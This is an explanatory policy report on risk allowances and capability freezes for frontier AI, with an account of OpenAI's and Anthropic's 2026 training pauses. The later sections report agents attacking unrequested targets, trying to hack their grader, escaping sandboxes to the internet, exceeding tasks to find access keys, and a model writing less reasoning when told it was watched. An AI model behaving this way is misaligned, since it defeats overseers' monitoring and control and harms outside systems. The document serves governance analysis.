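# Freezing frontier AI capabilities once a risk allowance runs out

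## Risk allowances and the stages of building a model

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They also publish policies on the catastrophes their models could contribute to, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, the spread of biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI systems. How much of that risk is acceptable remains an open question. One possible answer is a risk allowance, a fixed limit on the total probability of catastrophe from AI that a body accepts over a stated period. The allowance runs out once the estimated risk already taken equals the limit.

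A freeze is one possible response when a risk allowance runs out. Under a freeze, nobody may train a new model beyond a set ceiling, but people can keep using existing models and developers can still fine-tune them (train them further on narrower material). A full stop would also end the development of existing models. Whether a freeze is sensible depends on how risk adds up over time and which stage of building a model the ban applies to.

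### Risk per year and risk in total

The risk rate is the probability of catastrophe per year at a given moment. Cumulative risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens at some point over a span of time. Even a low rate produces a high cumulative risk if it lasts long enough. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) gives the formula for the simplest case, where the risk is r in each of N periods. The chance of getting through one period is 1 − r, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r)^N and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N. If the rate changes from year to year, the product of the yearly chances of survival replaces (1 − r)^N.

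Suppose a body accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe from AI over ten years, and that the annual risk starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year. These rates are hypothetical, but the same arithmetic would apply to real ones.

| Year | Risk in that year | Cumulative risk so far | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.30% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.60% | 0.40% |
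| 4 | 0.4% | 1.00% | 0.00% |

(The exact total after four years is 0.9965%, slightly below the plain sum, because a later year's risk counts only if the earlier years went well.) The allowance is used up with six years left. To keep the ten-year total within the limit, the risk would have to fall to zero from the fifth year on, which is much harder than keeping it from rising.

If no catastrophe happens during the four years, whether the risk already taken should still restrict what people do next depends on what the body wanted when it set the limit. If it wanted to limit the total risk of the project, it cannot start a new 1% allowance whenever the old one runs out, because ten allowances in a row carry a cumulative risk of about 9.6%, and a hundred carry about 63%. If it cared only about future risk, it would weigh that risk against future benefit at each decision and would not need an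 allowance.

The limit also depends on estimates. If analysts concluded in the third year that the first year's risk had been 1% rather than 0.1%, the allowance would already have been used up for most of the time that people were taking risks under it.

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known case for limiting total risk. His book *The Precipice* (2020) deals with existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A steady risk, even a low one, practically guarantees a catastrophe if it lasts long enough. Ord calculates that at 1% per century, humanity would have another hundred centuries on average. If each century's risk were instead a tenth smaller than the last (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the risks would never add up to more than 10%, and the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for good would be a little over 90%. Ord therefore calls for "a strict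 risk budget over our entire future", which he describes as a non-renewable resource. Michael Aird, whose post *What is existential security* collects the relevant passages, points out that the rate does not strictly have to fall. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

Thorstad doubts that cumulative risk over such spans is the right quantity to consider. People alive today can lower the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but they can do little about the risk a million centuries from now. A small change in cumulative risk can also correspond to an enormous change in risk per century. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. These objections apply to a budget for all time, but much less to a limit that covers ten or twenty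 years, because many of the people who set that limit will still be around to keep it.

The idea of agreeing on a risk bound in advance is older than the debate about AI. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined physicists' assessments of the remote chance that a collider experiment might cause a global catastrophe. One assessment put the probability below 2 in 100 million, which Kent noted only bounds the expected number of deaths at 120. He calculated that consistency with existing policy on radiation hazards would require a risk of no more than about 10^-15 per year, even if future generations were given no weight. He wanted society to agree on acceptable bounds well before any risky experiment, with experts who had no stake in the experiment taking part in the debate. By the same reckoning, the 1% allowance in the example above, which is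 just a round number, would correspond to some 80 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

### Limits on single decisions

Regulators in other industries mostly limit the rate of risk without capping the total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Expected accidents therefore rise with the number of flights and plants, and no rule grounds all aircraft after a set number of crashes.

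Societies can do without a limit on total risk where each accident can cause only limited harm. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, compares AI with building a bridge, where even a catastrophic failure will not kill a billion people. But leading AI developers talk of scenarios as extreme as human extinction. A limit on total risk makes most sense for harms that a society could not recover from.

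Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI considered three kinds of limit that could guide "go/no-go decisions" about whether to start a large training run or release a model. A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm that is too much to accept. A capability threshold is an ability beyond which a model is too dangerous without further safeguards. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. They argued that risk thresholds are the ideal guide in principle, because risk is what people actually care about, but that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and a hard numerical limit may tempt companies to produce artificially low ones. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely primarily on the capability thresholds.

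None of this limits the total risk. If the risks are independent, a company that accepts a 0.1% risk of catastrophe with every release has taken a cumulative risk of about 2% after twenty releases, even though it met its own limit each time. Five such companies together reach about 9.5%. A company can apply a limit per decision alone, on the day it has to decide, but a limit on the total requires somebody to add up the risks of all developers and divide the remaining allowance among them.

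Developers have adopted the capability thresholds but mostly left out the probabilities. Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks as they stood in early 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or provided for assigning probabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compares three developers' policies on cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting serious flaws in hardened systems without human help. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving a figure. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

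California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, define catastrophic risk by severity, as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. This definition identifies the kind of event an allowance would have to cover, but not how probable that event may be. Its threshold is also much lower than Ord's existential catastrophe, so the same 1% allowance would permit very different levels of risk under the two definitions.

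Anthropic has moved furthest towards assessing overall risk and away from a binding limit. Its earlier policy implied a pause if the company could not keep risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the February 2026 version dropped that commitment and introduced Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. The reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds given what competitors' models already do. Anthropic (2026) says that they "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026) grade risk in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

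Anthropic's reason for the change is that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. That is true, so a total risk allowance for society cannot rest on one company's policy. Marginal reasoning is also dangerous, because if each developer judges its addition small beside everyone else's, nobody is responsible for the sum.

Crossing a threshold does not necessarily halt anything either. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-offering document of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on what it expects from future models. According to Williams and Freund, reaching that threshold under the February policy commits the company to pursuing goals in its published safety roadmap. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that later in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario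 Amodei, called for legislation that would let regulators block the training or release of a model whose risks they deemed unacceptable. That would be a much stronger check, though it would still apply model by model.

The closest proposal to an allowance comes from the safety organisation SaferAI. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want regulators to set a risk tolerance, the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems. They describe it as a budget that developers may divide among different capabilities, so a company that wants better coding models would devote more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks. Developers that cannot achieve the safeguards the tolerance requires must pause development. But they express the tolerance per unit of time, for example as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model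 enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer could stay within that limit for ten years and end with a cumulative risk of 65%.

*CENTRY* (2026) also uses the term "risk budget", but for a single AI system. It assigns maximum risks to the system's data, hardware and models, adds them up, and tracks how much of the sum each component consumes at every instant. This budget limits the risk at any one time, so consumption can fall again, whereas risk from past years still counts against an allowance.

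A search of developers' frameworks, the two state laws and the research literature found no developer, regulator or standard that has adopted a numerical allowance for cumulative AI risk. This is partly because the risk is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues tried to convert thresholds into expected harm per year. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks using parameter values they chose themselves, but judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

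### How developers build a model

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text and other data. The result is called the base model. Post-training then shapes what the base model can do. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earned a reward. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or to act.

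Developers and users then add to the model by writing better prompts, connecting it to a web browser or code editor, or wrapping it in software that lets it work through a long task in many steps. Campos and colleagues call such additions "post-training enhancements", though they are not part of post-training, and note that they can significantly change what a model can do without further training.

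Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their training took more than 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues find the measure convenient because anyone with access to the records can count it and a developer can forecast it early. They call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. The count doesn't reflect the quality of the data or the training method, or any capabilities that tools add after training.

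A freeze usually targets pretraining, specifically the start of a run that would produce a more capable base model. Developers plan these runs well in advance. Campos and colleagues point out that developers can also use scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to the performance of the resulting model, to anticipate which capability thresholds the new model is likely to cross. An authority therefore has a definite event to forbid and some warning before it happens.

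Anthropic's latest delay falls at the same point. In a post of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January so that it could first strengthen its security and alignment work. Mathur reports him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay applies to one company, has a target date, and sets no limit on the next model's capabilities.

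## What a freeze permits and what it forbids

A freeze limits how capable the next model may be, whereas Anthropic's delay changes when that model arrives. The authority sets the capability ceiling at a measured level and keeps it there until the freeze ends. Companies may still train new models at or below the ceiling.

If companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. Businesses could keep finding new uses for these models, and researchers could keep studying them. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes a podcast about AI, made this point because many people think slowing AI down means switching off ChatGPT.

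A freeze lets a company repair its model, adapt it and teach it new skills, whereas a company under a full stop serves the same model, with the same flaws, until the stop ends.

### Five regimes

Besides a freeze and a full stop, a government could leave things as they are, slow development, or take existing models out of use. If it leaves things as they are, each developer decides what to train and release, within its own safety policy and laws such as California's SB 53.

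Under a slowdown, more capable models keep arriving, but later than they otherwise would. In September, Amodei (2026) argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on preventing risks could keep up, though he expected progress to seem fast even so. As a small first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that Amodei also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.

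Slowdowns can also be far-reaching without resembling a freeze. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes the slowdown that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wants the United States and China to agree on. Economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. A slowdown differs from a freeze because its ceiling still moves. A cap on training compute that rises a little each year, another option 80,000 Hours discusses, is a slowdown, and it would become a freeze if it were held constant.

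*How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, describes several detailed designs. One would make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use an AI model in their AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

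The group prefers to limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. In its illustration, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and the limit reduces that to about 40%. Like the tolerance Campos and colleagues proposed, this limits the rate of risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the cumulative risk would reach about 30% within a year.

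Under AI Futures Project's simplest option, companies would use their computing power only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. They could not train a new frontier model or improve an existing one, including models they use only internally. The group regards this as a stopgap. It admits that companies could generate training data beforehand for later use and that human engineers would go on making models cheaper to run.

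Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a global halt to both the development and deployment of frontier AI systems. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks the present course will probably lead to extinction. The halt would last until the field had justified confidence that it could resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades of research.

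Withdrawal takes existing models out of use. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that includes it. Under this scheme, when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and all participating developers stop developing and deploying similar models. They also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research.

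The table applies these definitions to eight activities. Its withdrawal column assumes that a full stop accompanies the withdrawal.

| Activity | Business as usual | Slowdown | Freeze | Full stop | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving existing models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unchanged | No |
| Safety fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless exempt | Only to repair a withdrawn model |
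| Fine-tuning for a trade, such as accounting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning that adds skill | Yes | Yes, with limits | Depends on whether an update counts as a new model | No | No |
| Training a small model on a large model's outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the ceiling | Only well behind the frontier | Only from weaker models |
| Training a new model below the ceiling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only well behind the frontier | Only well behind the withdrawn models |
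| Algorithm research | Yes | Yes, perhaps with less help from AI | Yes | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| A larger pretraining run | Yes | Yes, but later | No | No | No |

The most important open question about a freeze is whether it covers reinforcement learning, because post-training can add a good deal of capability. If the ceiling applies only to new base models, a company can keep training its existing model on harder tasks and sell the result, even if it ends up well above the ceiling. If the ceiling applies to every version that a company releases, the company has to test each update, and the developer already at the top loses much of its freedom to fine-tune.

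In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre gives a reason to treat pretraining and fine-tuning separately. He distinguishes developments that governments must prohibit, which should be defined as precisely as possible, from existing general-purpose systems, which institutions have to manage through many grey areas. He would define the prohibited category with hard caps on the computation used to train and run a model. A ban on larger pretraining runs fits that category fairly well, while fine-tuning clearly belongs in the grey areas.

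A freeze also permits algorithm research. Researchers can look for ways to reach a given capability with less compute, though they may not be able to apply the results above the ceiling until the freeze ends. Alaga and Schuett would stop developers from publishing related research during a pause, but are less certain about stopping the research itself.

### A safety update that adds skill

Suppose a company finds that its best model will write working attack code if the user disguises the request. It fine-tunes the model to spot such requests. This requires the model to get better at recognising attacks, and afterwards it also scores higher on a test of hacking skill. A freeze permits safety fine-tuning, but this update also makes the model more dangerous, which the freeze aims to prevent.

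AI Futures Project expects most research to combine safety and capability work. It also expects a regulator to find the two very difficult to separate, partly because the company knows far more about the work than the regulator does. Anthropic's 14-day rule has the same weakness because it exempts safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

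If a regulator judges an update by its purpose, companies have a reason to describe every update as safety work. Judging it by its result is stricter, because the company must test the model before and after the update and may not release a version that scores above the ceiling. But the leading company's best model is already at the ceiling, so any fix that happened to raise its score would break the rule. The regulator would have to allow a margin, measured from the model's score on the first day of the freeze. If the regulator measured from the previous version, monthly gains of half a point would add up to six points in a year without any single update breaking the rule.

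To get around the problem, AI Futures Project suggests that companies set aside computing power for safety research and publish the results, along with most of the code. A company that used this computing power to make its models more capable would use up its own allotment and share the gain with every competitor. Too much openness could make the safety work less useful, because companies would avoid testing it on their real systems for fear of revealing secrets. The group would therefore start with about 5% of computing power, little enough that it would not mind if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and later raise the share to 25%. The idea suits a slowdown better than a freeze, because publishing removes one company's advantage but also gives any capability gain to developers who would not have found it themselves.

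Alaga and Schuett's scheme avoids much of the difficulty with repairs because the dangerous model is out of service. Its developer isolates it, works out why it failed, fine-tunes it to be safer, and resumes other work only once the model meets safety thresholds. Under a freeze, the flawed model stays in public use while the regulator considers the repair, so slow approval is itself a risk. The regulator could let companies install urgent repairs at once and test them afterwards, provided they could restore the previous version.

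### A finished model that nobody has released

A freeze bans training beyond the ceiling, but a developer may have finished training a model more capable than any on sale a week before the freeze began. If the authority sets the ceiling at the most capable model anyone has trained, the developer can release this one, and publicly available models become more capable after the freeze starts. If it sets the ceiling at the most capable model on sale, the developer cannot release a model that was expensive to train.

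Companies already hold finished models back for months. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and in November the company was withholding some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse.

Holding a model back for years would be harder. Aguirre warns that a developer that has spent heavily on a system will face enormous pressure to use it, and that people will be tempted to leak or steal it. He considers it dangerous to build systems before deciding whether they are unsafe. 80,000 Hours similarly objects to safety checkpoints that apply only when a model is already close to dangerous, because by then hackers could steal the model, or a sufficiently capable one might try to escape.

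A company could also use an unreleased model internally, for instance to write code and run experiments for its successor. AI Futures Project's pause would rule this out, because companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A freeze alone would allow it, since it limits what companies train, not how they use the models they have. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has called for a negotiated freeze with China on both training and releasing new models. Her proposal would keep a finished but unreleased model from customers, but whether its developer could still use it internally would depend on how the agreement defined release.

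Advance notice makes the problem worse. If a government announced a freeze three months ahead, developers would have a strong incentive to finish their largest training runs before the deadline. The government could remove that incentive by setting the ceiling at the best model that existed on the day of the announcement. It would then have to require developers to lock away or delete any stronger model they had lawfully trained in the meantime.

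### Whose level counts

A freeze's effect on developers behind the frontier depends on where it caps them. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Holding each developer at its own level would keep the institute behind until the freeze ends, while a common ceiling at the leaders' level would let it keep training until it catches up.

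Freezing each developer separately keeps the number of companies with the most capable models from growing, but it also protects the companies that already have them. Bellamy said that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission, expected locked-out rivals to sell themselves to the incumbents or go out of business. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, capital and distribution.

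A common ceiling partly addresses this complaint. Smaller developers could match the leaders' models because the leaders would no longer be moving ahead. In that respect, smaller developers might do better than under business as usual, though they would still have less money and fewer customers than the leaders.

Letting more developers reach the ceiling would also put more dangerous models in more hands. Each of those developers would be another target for thieves, and some would have weaker safeguards than today's leaders. If a developer let anyone download a model at the ceiling, nobody could recall it or make every user install a fix. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that restricting access would not work for such models, and advised developers in their scheme not to open-source frontier models. A common ceiling would need a similar rule.

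The choice between holding each country at its own level and setting a common ceiling decides whether states can reach an agreement at all. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Holding each country at its own level would do that. A common ceiling would let China catch up, but the United States would give up its lead. AI Futures Project estimates that the lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms.

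The lead also protects against cheating. According to NPR, Amodei wants any agreement with China either to have "ironclad verifiability" or to be so limited that a breach would not be "militarily existential". A country that secretly broke the ceiling would move ahead at once if the two were level, but if it started a year behind, the other side would have some time to find out and respond.

### The case for a middle path

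The argument for a freeze rather than a slowdown or a full stop rests on three premises: most of the added risk comes from more capable models, most of the near-term benefit can come from present ones, and people will accept a freeze more readily than a stop.

Even thezvi, a blogger who calls Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. On that view, the main danger comes from systems more capable than a freeze would allow.

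Others think present models are already too dangerous, or at least that nobody can show otherwise. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's model Astra. Astra detected that it was being tested in about half of the safety tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A freeze at Astra's level would allow it to stay in service.

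Present models also help build their successors. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. The stronger the models a freeze leaves in use, the faster someone who broke the rules could use them to build a much more dangerous one. Raising the capability limit slightly may therefore reduce safety much more than the small increase in capability suggests.

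Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that people who don't know where the danger begins should stop altogether. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, where slowing to 50 would not remove the danger. He was criticizing Amodei's slowdown, and a freeze would meet much of his objection. But capabilities would still advance as developers fine-tuned their existing models. Even if a freeze kept new capabilities from adding risk, those models would continue to add to the cumulative total.

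The evidence for the premise about benefits is thinner. 80,000 Hours says that people have used only a small part of what present models can do, and that these models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Amodei measures the loss against what future models might do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and notes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but also supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

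Both men run companies that sell newer models, but that doesn't mean the lost benefits aren't real. Nobody in this exchange estimates what share of the benefit depends on models that don't exist yet. The size of the loss depends heavily on how long the freeze lasts. Businesses and hospitals could spend most of a one-year freeze learning to use the models they already have. If the freeze lasted several decades, the main loss would be treatments that only a better model could have found. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the drawbacks of the halt they propose.

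Supporters of pacing also worry about using up the lead over China too early. AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is most valuable late, when models have automated much of AI research, because moving too fast is then riskier and more capable models can help with safety work. If the United States can give up only about a year of its lead, a freeze now might use time that it would need more later. The group is divided on whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately. Starting early would build experience and make later restrictions easier, while waiting risks the government changing its mind. Starting early might also reduce the lead only slightly if American companies used the time to improve their security, because China could then steal less from them.

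The premise that companies would accept a freeze is plausible for the leaders, since they could keep selling their products. It is much less plausible for their competitors, as the complaints from Bellamy and Frosst show. Companies that agreed on a freeze among themselves could also face legal trouble. NPR reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged illegal agreement to slow development, which they say will delay improvements to subscriptions they pay for.

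Governments have shown little support for the milder options either. In September 2026, President Trump repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development, as the L.A. Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports, and senior US officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement with China. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of fearmongering. But China's spy chief warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and one US official told the newspaper that the article reflected private thinking inside the Chinese government.

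Officials who worry about verification may find a full stop to training easier to accept than a freeze. AI Futures Project recommends starting with the pause it proposes partly because it is relatively simple to enforce. If companies must use all their computing power to serve customers, any training run is a violation. Under a freeze, companies may lawfully train on the same chips, so an inspector has to find out what they are training and how capable it will be.

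## Training pauses called for or carried out since 2023

No government has imposed a freeze, and no frontier developer has committed to a fixed ceiling. The nearest cases are a 2023 open letter that asked for something close to a freeze, and four partial halts by OpenAI and Anthropic since July 2026.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing | All training | Six months proposed |
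| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, tests, service to customers | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Other training, service to customers | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Service to customers | 11 days |
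| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of the next frontier model; general release of new frontier models | Smaller research, service to customers | At least six weeks |

### The letter of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all developers to spend six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. People could have kept using GPT-4 and developers could have trained weaker systems, so the proposal was close to a capability freeze at GPT-4's level. The letter included no test for whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but the leading developers did not pause, so no method of verification was needed.

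Amodei thinks the letter came too early. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reports that Amodei argued in his September essay that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or run cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment risks to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria, and he finds today's models far more instructive. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment research.

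This is a good argument about alignment research, but a weaker one about the other purposes of a pause. Governments could have used six months in 2023 to write rules for testing and to agree on how to inspect a training run, and neither job requires a dangerous model. Developers also had less to lose then, whereas Anthropic made its decision to delay this autumn while preparing to sell $81 billion of shares.

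### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Ball's summary of Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them.

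OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the other work case by case. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reports that the company next paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI continued smaller training runs to gather evidence of how its models behaved before starting the largest one. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

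OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it had concluded that its model Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still on hold, waiting to move to better isolated systems, and safety research had priority. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

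OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, which a freeze may allow, but announced no halt to pretraining, the stage a freeze targets. A freeze prevents developers from creating a more capable model. OpenAI's halt dealt with a model that could do damage during its own training and testing, because developers give models tools at those stages and let them act. An incident like the one at Hugging Face could therefore happen during a freeze.

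Some of the changes OpenAI made were permanent. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing of its stronger models that involves tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity. This standing rule for very small pauses may do more for safety than the two-week pause did.

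Another escape occurred on 20 September despite the new safeguards, a little over three weeks after the largest run restarted. A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, a much wider halt than the one in August. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, it had emerged shortly before the escape that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

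During its 11-day training pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run code. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that the agents discovered previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

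### Anthropic delays before anything goes wrong

Anthropic's first halt came after its agents, like OpenAI's, had taken real-world actions against instructions. In a post of 31 August, it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 had kept its initial belief that it was in a simulation.

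After the Hugging Face attack, safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development, and some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer's pauses. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, was pleased but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

Amodei describes the November delay as proactive. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Mathur reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

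Customers will notice little of the pause. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current models remain available. The company has put the general release of new frontier models on hold, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. The latest update came out on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Smaller research projects also continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), which cites the notes to Amodei's essay. Amodei acknowledges there that this research will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

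Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The delay looks smaller beside the recent growth in Anthropic's own speed. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story.

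The delay offsets only part of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Even if it set the company back six full weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year at the doubled speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, and even at 1.3 the company would make about 60 weeks' worth. The actual loss is probably less than six weeks, since post-training and smaller research continue.

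### Dates that only the company knows

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause happened, since outsiders didn't see the original November date and won't see the day pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be using its computing power to post-train them, as it would have done anyway.

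Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. In its share-offering document of 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, to protect its weights from theft. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something. Another commenter expected an employee to speak out if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. These points don't establish the delay's length, because the company could have chosen an original date that made the delay look longer.

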